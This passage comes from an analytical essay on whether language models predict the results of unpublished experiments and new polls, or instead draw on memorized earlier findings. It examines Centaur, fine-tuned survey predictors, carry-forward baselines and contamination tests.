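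Lehr and colleagues also argue that a language model can't predict a finding that nothing in its training data suggests, just as an AI in the 16th century, however powerful, could not have located Jupiter's moons without data from a telescope. This is true as stated, but it depends on a narrow meaning of "novel", because existing data can imply a finding that nobody has made yet. Nobody had recorded Neptune as a planet when, in 1846, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier worked out its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and observers then found it close to where he had predicted. Existing data may or may not imply an unpublished treatment effect in this way, and a researcher can't tell which from a publication date.

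### Why the results differ

GPT-4 made the predictions in all three projects, so the choice of model can't explain why it did well on survey experiments and on anger but badly on most of the country data. Model choice can matter a great deal within a project. In Lippert's, GPT-3.5 scored .07, far below GPT-4. The two models had the same documented cutoff, so the gap isn't due to one having read more recent text. Both are far behind the best models available in 2026, and newer ones may do better on all these tasks.

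The results were unavailable at the cutoff in all three cases, so publication dates alone don't explain the difference either. The projects differ more in what information the researchers gave the model. In a survey experiment, the prompt describes the treatment that causes the effect. If the prompt says that a carbon tax comes with a rebate, the model can use what it has learned about money, fairness and politics to predict how people will react. When it has to predict how quickly people in Portugal associate old age with unpleasant words, it has little more to go on than the name of the country. Its prediction then depends on whether it already has relevant information about Portugal, which makes this task closer to the search for Jupiter's moons.

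This explanation fits the three projects, but it is based on only a few tasks. A direct test would have a model predict treatment effects on both people's answers and their reaction times in the same unpublished experiments. If the model predicted the effects on answers but not on reaction times, that would suggest its accuracy depends more on the type of measure than on whether it is predicting an experiment.

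The high rate of false effects that Cui and colleagues found doesn't contradict the .90 correlation either. They tested whether differences were significant, while Hewitt and colleagues tested whether larger predicted effects went with larger real ones. A model that exaggerates every effect and varies its answers too little can produce many false significant results and still rank the effects in the right order.

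### Models trained on people's answers

The models described so far learned about people mainly as a by-product of learning to predict text. Some researchers now fine-tune a finished model, or train it further, on individual people's answers from past experiments. This is deliberate answer exposure, so the validity of the test depends on which data the researchers hold out from training.

| Held out | What fine-tuning still includes | What success shows |
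|---|---|---|
| Some participants | Other people's answers to the same questions in the same conditions | The model can predict more answers from an experiment it has trained on |
| Some conditions | Answers from the study's other conditions | The model can predict the effect of a new version of a familiar stimulus |
| Whole studies | Answers from other studies, possibly similar ones | The model can predict a study that fine-tuning did not include |

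Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced in *Nature* in 2025, is the best-known example. They made it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In their main test, they used participants whose choices had been left out of the training data. Centaur predicted these people's choices better than the original Llama model, and in almost every experiment better than the specialized models psychologists had built for the task. But it had trained on other people's choices in the same experiments, so this test doesn't measure how well it would predict choices in a new one.

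Binz and colleagues therefore added harder tests, in which Centaur also beat the alternatives. They gave a familiar task a different story, changed a task's structure by adding an option, and used a kind of problem absent from the fine-tuning data. These tests do hold out conditions and whole studies, but they involve far fewer experiments than the main test.

In most of these experiments, a person makes a long series of choices, and Centaur is given the earlier ones before predicting the next, which can help a great deal. Someone who has just won money on the left-hand slot machine will often choose it again, and a program can learn this habit without understanding the task. Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University tested whether Centaur relied on such patterns by removing the instructions or replacing them with an order always to give the same answer. If Centaur had been following the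 instructions, it should have given that same answer, but it often continued to predict what people had chosen in the original task. Liu and Ding concluded that it relied more on statistical cues in the data than on understanding the task. Their check covered only a few tasks, but the result is consistent with Centaur's incomplete response to Schröder and colleagues' edited sentences.

Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) focused on the harder test in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. They collected 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 social science experiments with openly available data, and fine-tuned several models on part of it. On studies left out of fine-tuning completely, their best model, Socrates-Qwen-14B, matched the distribution of people's answers 36% better than before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning helped more when the held-out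 material was a new condition from a study the model had already trained on, as one would expect if part of the benefit comes from learning about the particular study.

Leaving a study out of fine-tuning doesn't remove it from the text used to train the base model. All 210 experiments had open data, so that text could have included their articles, questionnaires and data files. The same is true of the experiments used to test Centaur.

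The comparison with the base model removes some of this problem. Both versions had the same earlier exposure, so if it helped them equally, it would not contribute to the 36%. But it may have helped the fine-tuned version more. A base model could have retained a study's result and still answer badly because it gives nearly everyone the same rating. Fine-tuning trains it to spread its answers as people do, and the retained result might only then affect its predictions. A researcher could rule this out by testing the fine-tuned model only on studies whose results became public after the base model's cutoff, or on the unpublished part of an archive like Ashokkumar's.

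### Is an unpublished study really new?

A study that a model has not read may still closely resemble studies it has read. For example, political scientists have often tested whether people like a policy more when their own party endorses it. If an unpublished experiment tests this with a new policy, a model could predict the result correctly by repeating the usual finding. On this view, the .90 for unpublished studies shows only that GPT-4 can generalize to studies that resemble published ones.

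The psychologist Bradley Love drew a similar conclusion after language models outperformed experts at predicting the results of neuroscience studies. In Lab News' *LLMs’ neuroscience predictions leave the experts trailing*, he said their success suggests that much of science is not truly novel and conforms to existing patterns. Lehr's results are consistent with this, since GPT-4 did best on the attitude people had written about most.

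The objection is right about the limits of the evidence, but it doesn't show that the unpublished test was contaminated. Human experts also use earlier studies to predict similar new ones, and a researcher planning another party endorsement experiment would benefit from a model that does this reliably. The claim that success goes "no further" than similar studies is more doubtful. The 70 experiments can't establish that unless someone measures how similar each one was to the published literature and checks whether the model was less accurate on the less similar ones.

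A useful baseline would predict, for each unpublished effect, the effect found in the most similar study that was public before the cutoff. The model's gain over this baseline is

gain = |nearest published effect − human effect| − |model's prediction − human effect|.

A model that only copied the nearest published result would, on average, be about as accurate as the baseline. Suppose that on studies with a close published match, the baseline's average error is 0.09 standard deviations and the model's is 0.08. If the baseline's error on studies without a close match is 0.25 and the model's is 0.12, the model has learned something that carries over to less familiar experiments. If the model's error on those studies is instead 0.24, the objection that it only copies the nearest result is correct.

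People who don't know the results would have to judge the similarity, and they should consider the mechanism as well as the topic. An experiment on a tax rebate and one on free school lunches share few words, but both may test whether people support a policy more when it benefits them personally. Measuring only the overlap in wording would make the second experiment look more novel than it is.

Studies that surprised human forecasters would be the most revealing. Models and experts can usually both succeed by expecting the typical result, such as that anger makes a person seem less warm. But when experts expect a backlash against angry women and none appears, a model that copies the literature gets the wrong answer. Researchers would have to identify such cases from forecasts recorded before the results were known, and they would need many of them, because some surprises are sampling noise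 that no one could have predicted.

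## Predicting polls and surveys

In polling, the most similar published result is often an earlier result for the same question. Pollsters repeat questions for decades to track opinion, which usually changes slowly. A model can therefore predict a poll taken long after its training cutoff by repeating the previous figure. Checking that the poll came after the cutoff won't reveal this, because the new figure wasn't in the training data.

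### Repeating the last result

Suppose a pollster asks about the same three policies in two polls, four years apart, and a model's training data include only the first. The figures are percentages of respondents in favor.

| Policy | Old poll | New poll | Real change | Model's prediction | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free school lunches | 62 | 60 | −2 | 66 | +4 |
| Lowering the voting age | 35 | 37 | +2 | 40 | +5 |
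| Banning phones in classrooms | 48 | 55 | +7 | 56 | +8 |

Someone who simply repeats the old figures gets a correlation of .94 with the new ones and an average error of 3.7 points, with no insight into opinion. The correlation is high because the policies differ in popularity far more than any of them changed. If the old figures have a standard deviation of S across questions, and the changes are unrelated to them and have a standard deviation of s, the expected correlation is

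r = S / √(S² + s²).

With S = 15 points and s = 4, the correlation is .97. A model with a correlation of .97 may therefore have predicted the results no better than old published polls would.

The obvious control is to score the carry-forward baseline on the same questions and report how much of its error the model removes:

gain = 1 − (model's average error / baseline's average error).

In the example, the model's average error is 3.3 points, only 9% lower than the baseline's. Where opinion has moved steadily for years, a stricter baseline would continue the trend instead of repeating the last figure.

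Researchers can also score predictions of the change between polls instead of the level. In the example, the model's predicted levels are too high for every policy, but its predicted changes correlate at .98 with the real ones, and the phone ban gained the most, as the model predicted. Three questions are far too few to establish skill, and two of the changes may not be real. With 1,000 people in each poll, the difference between two percentages near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a 2-point shift could easily be noise.

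Scores for change have a less obvious flaw, because the researcher subtracts the same old poll from both the prediction and the new result. If the old poll is 3 points too high by chance, both differences are 3 points too low, which makes them look related even if the model can't predict the change. To avoid this, the researcher can split the old sample at random and use one half for each subtraction.

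Asking a model for the old figures doesn't settle whether it used them. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) reports one of the few recall tests on poll results. The researchers gave three models the survey, wave and question, and allowed them to answer "unknown". The models declined to give the published figures in all 180 replies. In a separate test, the researchers asked the models where their own estimates came from, and 30 of 90 replies named the right survey or polling organization. None of the 45 replies about questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, named the right source, and 20 named the Pew Research Center instead. The paper concludes only that the models didn't produce the published tables, because they could still have learned approximate figures from earlier waves.

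### What published percentages are worth

The first studies of simulated survey respondents used models that are long obsolete, and they didn't separate these explanations. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants in the American National Election Study and had it answer as they might. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) gives the resulting correlations as .90 to .94. Santurkar and colleagues then found that models' opinions were closer to those of some demographic groups than others. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), Bisbee and colleagues showed in 2024 that simulated answers can misrepresent how opinion varies in the population and within subgroups.

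A later comparison found that an older statistical method needed data from relatively few people to match the best language models. In *LLMs, Virtual Users, and Bias*, Sinacola, Pachot and Petit (2025) had models predict how 384 people answered 30 yes-or-no questions in the World Values Survey, given their age, religion, country and other characteristics. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 71% of answers correct. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 71.6% after training on 1% of the dataset, or roughly 940 other people. With 95% of the data it reached 74.9%. The language models needed no survey data from the researchers, which is an advantage for a new question but matters less for a question with published results.

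Published percentages don't show how one person's answers fit together, so a model could memorize them exactly and still lack that information. For example, two surveys can have the same percentages for every question even if the people who favor gun control also favor higher taxes in only one of them. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured how far each real respondent's full set of answers was from that of the nearest simulated respondent. On two American social surveys, under the main settings, all six models did worse than a program that drew each answer independently from the real percentages. That program used only information that a published table of results would contain. Combinations of answers make a useful extra test because news stories seldom report them, although a model could still have trained on the survey's raw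 data file.

### What people think others would pay for the climate

In 2021 and 2022, the Global Climate Change Survey asked 129,902 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income each month to fight global warming, and how many others in their country they thought would. Worldwide, 69% were willing, but the average guess was 43%. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, January 2026) reports how well four models predicted the average guess in each country.

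The survey's results were published in a journal article in February 2024 and on a website that April. GPT-4o mini's documented training cutoff, October 2023, was before the release, and the other three models' cutoffs were after it. The paper's discussion, however, lists GPT among the models trained after the release, which contradicts the dates in its methods section. The researchers first gave the models only a country's name, then added information about its age profile, education, religiosity, income, inequality, temperature and the share of people who were themselves willing to pay.

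| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cutoff | July 2024 | August 2024 | October 2023 | January 2025 |
| Average error, country name only | 7.6 | 8.1 | 9.0 | 13.0 |
| Average error, name and people's own willingness | 5.4 | 5.4 | 13.8 | 14.9 |
| Average error, all information | 4.6 | 7.0 | 13.2 | 14.8 |
| Rise in error when the willingness figure was false | 0.8 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 3.8 |

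The errors are in percentage points. The full-prompt errors are averages over repeated random samples of 20% of the countries. On the same samples, an ordinary regression fitted to the other countries had an error of 4.8, so Claude did about as well without being fitted to any of them.

To test whether the models were remembering the results, Powdthavee and Geiger removed one kind of information at a time from the full prompt. Claude's error stayed between 5.1 and 5.3 points without details such as religion or temperature, but rose by 1.5 points without people's own willingness. Llama's error rose by 2.2 points without willingness. Across all the removals, Llama's error ranged from 5.4 to 8.2 points, GPT's from 11.9 to 15.9, and Gemini's from 14.3 to 18.8.

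They then put false information in the prompt. In one test, they told the models that 75% of people were willing to pay where at most half were, and that 15% were willing elsewhere. The increase in error was statistically significant for every model except Claude. In another test, they attached a rich country's data to a poor country's name, and the reverse. In a third, they replaced low national incomes with $65,000 per person and high ones with $2,000. Neither the swapped names nor the false incomes changed any model's error by as much as one point. They argue that a model relying on memory would have followed the country's name, and conclude that the models reasoned from the data in the prompt.

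The tests make exact recitation very unlikely, because a model that could recite 125 national figures wouldn't miss by 5 points or need to be told how many people were willing to pay. They are much weaker evidence against a rough memory. For example, a model with no memory of the results might miss by 10 points with the full prompt and by 13 without the willingness figure. If a rough memory moved every prediction halfway to the truth, those errors would become 5 and 6.5. Removing the figure would then raise the error by 1.5 points, as it did for Claude. Halving all the errors would also preserve the pattern of larger errors in poorer and less connected countries, another finding the paper cites against memorization.

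The result for the false willingness figures is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion. If 70% of people in a country are willing to pay and people guess 43%, a model that reasons from a prompt giving the false figure of 15% should predict a much lower guess and miss by perhaps 20 points. Claude's error rose by less than one point on average, so it can't have depended much on the false figures. It may have relied on general knowledge of the country, on the idea that people usually guess near 40%, or on memory of the survey.

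A model could have matched the predictions made from country names alone by remembering the worldwide figure of 43% from a news story. Guessing the same average for all 125 countries would miss by roughly 7 points, as estimated from the error and fit of the published regression, and no model did better than that when given only the country's name. Swapping the country names doesn't rule this out, because the worldwide figure is the same whatever a country is called. The researchers also swapped names only in the full prompt, so the swap doesn't test the predictions made from names alone.

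The row for country names provides the best evidence against memorization. GPT-4o mini, whose training data ended before the article came out, missed by 9.0 points, and its confidence interval overlaps those of Claude and Llama. Gemini had the latest cutoff and did worst. Evidently, a model did not need to know the results to get a moderate score, and knowing them was not enough to get a good one. But the models also differ in ability, and an earlier draft of the article may have been online before February 2024. Comparing two versions of one company's model, one trained before the article's release and one after, would be more informative.

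Two further safeguards do little to rule out contamination. The researchers told the models to treat the task as new and not to use memorized statistics, but this method has failed elsewhere, and the instruction named several of the relevant surveys' authors. They also tested 24 questions about how many Americans support various climate policies. Llama missed by 3.7 points, Claude by 8.3 and GPT by 17.0, while Gemini gave no answers. At least one of the three sources for those questions dates from 2022, before all four models' training cutoffs, so memorized answers could have affected this check more than the main test.

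### Family values in 32 countries

Besides their moral scenarios, Dillion and colleagues tested models on the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), in which research teams in many countries ask the same questions. They chose 38 questions about family values from its 2022 survey, which covered 32 countries, and had GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B estimate the average answers. The final data file came out on August 22, 2025, after both models' training cutoffs. The main test used 36 of the questions and left out two that asked for a number, such as the ideal number of children.

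| | Correlation, country averages | Mean squared error, country averages | Correlation, averages over all countries | Mean squared error, averages over all countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | .60 | 0.43 | .68 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .50 | 0.34 | .52 | 0.23 |

The release date gives less protection than it seems to, because most of the questions were old. According to GESIS's *Family and Changing Gender Roles*, the survey ran in 1988, 1994, 2002 and 2012, and later rounds partly repeated earlier ones. The questionnaire, ISSP's *Family and Changing Gender Roles V* (2021), marks every question as new or repeated. Counting those marks gives 25 repeats among 42 opinion questions. If Dillion and colleagues drew their 38 questions from these 42, between 21 and 25 had been asked before. The repeats include whether a preschool child suffers if the mother works, and the new questions include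 whether a couple should ask a lonely widowed father to move in.

Some of the 2022 answers were also public before the final file. SWISSUbase's *MOSAiCH 2022. Measurement and Observation of Social Attitudes in Switzerland* (2023) dates the Swiss data to March 3, 2023, more than two years earlier. ISSP's undated notice *Just published* announced a partial release with answers from 22 of the 32 countries.

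If the early releases had helped, the models should have done better on those 22 countries than on the other ten. Averaging the published errors by country shows no such advantage. GPT-4.1's mean squared error was 0.44 for the 22 countries and 0.42 for the rest, and Llama's was 0.37 and 0.29. Switzerland ranked 21st of the 32 countries in accuracy for GPT-4.1 and fourth for Llama. This is only modest evidence because the countries differ in other ways, but it suggests the early releases did not inflate the scores much.

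The scores themselves are poor. The published correlations, slopes and errors together imply that the human averages had a variance of about 0.41 across countries and questions. Guessing the overall average, 2.86, for every question in every country would therefore have given a mean squared error of about 0.41, slightly better than GPT-4.1's 0.43. For averages over all countries, the same method would have given about 0.23, which equals Llama's error and beats GPT-4.1's. The correlations show that the models could partly predict which answers would be higher, but their figures were inaccurate.

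Even the correlation may come partly from the answer scales. Some questions have three options and others five or seven, so a program that always chose the middle of the scale would tend to give higher numbers on longer scales, where people's averages were also higher. Other questions have options with no natural order, so averaging the option numbers means very little. For example, people could say that families, government agencies, nonprofits, private providers or employers should provide childcare.

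GPT-4.1 did much better when prompted for the share of people who would choose each option. Over all countries combined, those shares had an average total variation distance of 0.13 from the real ones, compared with 0.52 when the researchers prompted the model 500 times to answer as one randomly chosen participant. The stated shares also had an average earth mover's distance of 0.28, so the averages they imply were off by at most 0.28 points on average. GPT-4.1 evidently had more information about the answers than its direct estimates of the averages showed. Poor results from role-play are therefore weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on a survey's results.

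Dillion and colleagues didn't report a carry-forward baseline. For the repeated questions, this baseline would predict that each country's answers stayed the same as in 2012, if the country took part that year, and it would probably be hard to beat. Attitudes toward same-sex couples raising children may have changed too much over ten years for old answers to work well, which makes those questions especially useful for testing a model. The data are now easy to get because ISSP (2026) has released a combined file covering 1988 to 2022. A researcher could also score the new and repeated questions separately. If a model beat simple baselines only on the repeated ones, a likely reason would be that its training data included old results.

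### Questions no pollster had asked

When a survey question has never been asked before, a model has no earlier result to repeat. Verasight, a company that sells survey data from real people, has run several tests that include such questions. In *Synthetic Sampling Report* (Morris, 2025), the average error on overall percentages ranged from 4 to 23 points depending on the model, and the differences grew on questions that went beyond the models' training data. According to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, the error in that first test was around 4 points for approval of Donald Trump, but the models did badly on novel questions and less polarized ones.

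Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* links this contrast to training data, since models could learn from the thousands of results about Trump that pollsters have published. A 4-point error isn't impressive for such a question anyway, because a president's approval rating seldom changes much from month to month, and repeating the last poll might do better.

The company's explanation, that models remember past polls, is plausible, but party identity could also explain the result. Whether Americans approve of Trump depends heavily on their party, and the company's first study included party identity in the description of each simulated person. A model could predict that Republicans mostly approve and Democrats mostly don't, and get close to the total without having seen any polls. Party identity helps little on a question that doesn't divide the parties. To separate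 the two explanations, a researcher would need new questions that split people by party and old questions that don't. Models should do well on old questions of both kinds if memory of past polls matters most, and on divisive questions, new or old, if party matters most.

A question can be hard for a model to predict for reasons other than being new. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) compared model predictions with the Cooperative Election Study, then used a regression to predict the model's errors. Using only the question's text, the demographic group and some details of the prompt, the regression explained about half the variation in one measure of error on held-out data. Adding the number of earlier polls on each question to such a regression would show whether past publication improves accuracy after controlling for topic and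 group.

The choice of questions also matters, because a company that sells human answers benefits when simulated ones fail. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* describes a later test in which the company asked 2,000 American adults questions that pollsters and market researchers had submitted in December 2025, then had a model answer for the same people based on their demographic traits. Morris and Leff (2026) concluded in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* that the simulated answers failed to match the real ones on both political and nonpolitical questions. Using outside questions reduces the risk that the company picked hard ones, but some of them may have resembled published polls.

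Asking about invented products is a convenient way to guarantee that a question is new. For its *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research*, Verasight asked more than 1,500 adults in September 2025 about several made-up caffeinated drinks for the fall. No earlier poll could have covered those drinks, but a model's training data may well have included information about the popularity of pumpkin spice.

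Other pollsters have found faults that don't depend on whether a question is new. The Pew Research Center has run its own experiments, and says studies find that AI estimates reflect stereotypes of groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones, and understate disagreement. Gallup sees possible uses for AI in drafting and testing questions before a survey, but says it will never present simulated responses as human ones. A model with these faults could do badly on new questions even if it did not rely on memory for old ones, so researchers should measure its errors on both old and new questions.

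### When opinion moves after the cutoff

The hardest test for a model that repeats old results is a question on which opinion has since shifted. Few studies seem to have tested this cleanly. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) comes close in design, with daily predictions from several models during the 2024 American presidential campaign. The paper contrasts fast-moving views of candidates with more stable opinion on issues. It also notes that models with internet access can take in new information during the campaign. That may be useful to a campaign, but such a model can also look up the latest poll, and matching a poll it has read isn't evidence that it can predict opinion.

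Giving a model the news without poll results would be a fairer way to keep it up to date. Harvard's Ash Center has published a proposal to show each simulated person the news and social media that someone from the same demographic group would see. But news stories often quote polls, so a researcher testing this idea would have to remove the poll results first.

Simulated panels can also show changes of opinion that never happened. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) asked simulated people the same questions twice, independently, and counted how often an answer crossed the midpoint of the scale. With a Qwen model, 14.9% to 18.1% of answers crossed it under the standard methods, and 7.4% did under the paper's own method. Among real people who answered ten days apart, the rate was 8.1%. Random switches in opposite directions partly cancel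 in an overall percentage, but they would badly mislead someone studying which individuals had changed their minds.

A researcher testing predictions of change also has to choose the questions before seeing the new answers. Choosing the questions on which opinion moved most guarantees that the carry-forward baseline will do badly, and makes almost any other prediction look good. It's better to take every question in the next round of an existing survey, record the model's and the baseline's predictions before interviews begin, and report all the results. The researcher can then look separately at the questions where opinion moved by more than sampling error, and check whether the model also predicted large shifts where opinion didn't move. Comparing polls taken a similar length of time after the model's training cutoff would keep the researcher from mistaking the benefit of recent training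 data for skill at prediction.
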